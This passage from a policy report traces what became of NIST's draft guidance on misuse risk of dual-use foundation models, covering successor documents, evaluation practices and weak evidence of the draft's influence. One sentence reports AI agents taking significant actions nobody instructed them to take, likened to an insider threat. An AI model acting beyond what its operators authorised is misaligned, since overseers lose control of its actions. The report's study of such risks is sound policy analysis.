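The change of government is the most likely explanation, but it did not legally prevent the work. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed one basis for the guidelines, but NIST had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST had copied the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into its own glossary, so the text would still make sense without the order. The subject also remained a priority. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) includes in CAISI's work the assessment of models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the same fields that the new appendices cover.

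CAISI and other parts of NIST have instead published several narrower documents:

- NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft called NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. It covers how to choose automated tests, run them and report the results.
- NIST's *New Report* introduced NIST AI 800-3, which explains how statistical models can make test results more reliable.
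- NIST AI 800-4 summarises workshops and published research on what happens after deployment, according to NIST.
- A preliminary Cyber AI Profile, on which NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, deals partly with stopping AI-enabled attacks, from the defenders' side.

These documents develop parts of the old guidelines, mainly those on measuring what models can do and tracking what happens afterwards, but they do not replace the advice on how much risk to accept or when to delay a release. Automated tests are only one of the methods in the second draft, and usually among the cheapest. NIST said CAISI expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. NIST took comments on 800-2 for 60 days but did not plan to publish them, whereas NTIA had published the comments it received.

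*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. Such actions resemble the insider threat that the Institute for Security and Technology had described, but the document does not cover people who misuse a model.

### What force the draft has had

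The guidelines were always voluntary, and no law, government contract or developer's safety framework is known to depend on them. But developers use many of the safeguards that NIST recommended. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, describes five current methods, all of which are in the second draft: filtering training data, further training to make models safer, monitoring, access control and testing before release.

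This is weak evidence of influence, because NIST had taken many of its ideas from developers. In the notes to its first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cited the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as academic research. A company that follows the same practices today may be following its own earlier policy.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers evaluators to CAISI's newer document, NIST AI 800-2, for advice on testing AI agents. NIST reports that CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, evaluate AI products during procurement. That agreement could make test results matter to companies that want government customers, but because it concerns evaluation, it would not by itself give force to NIST's advice on releasing models.

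The government's most direct plan for testing dangerous capabilities took shape outside the NIST guidance, in the White House's unpublished framework. NIST's advice on measuring hacking ability is unfinished but public.

SIIA had feared that lawmakers would turn NIST's advice into legal duties before anyone knew how to carry it out. California came somewhat close to doing this in 2025, when it passed a law requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks. But the law does not name NIST AI 800-1, and a developer could reasonably argue that an unfinished draft is not a national standard.
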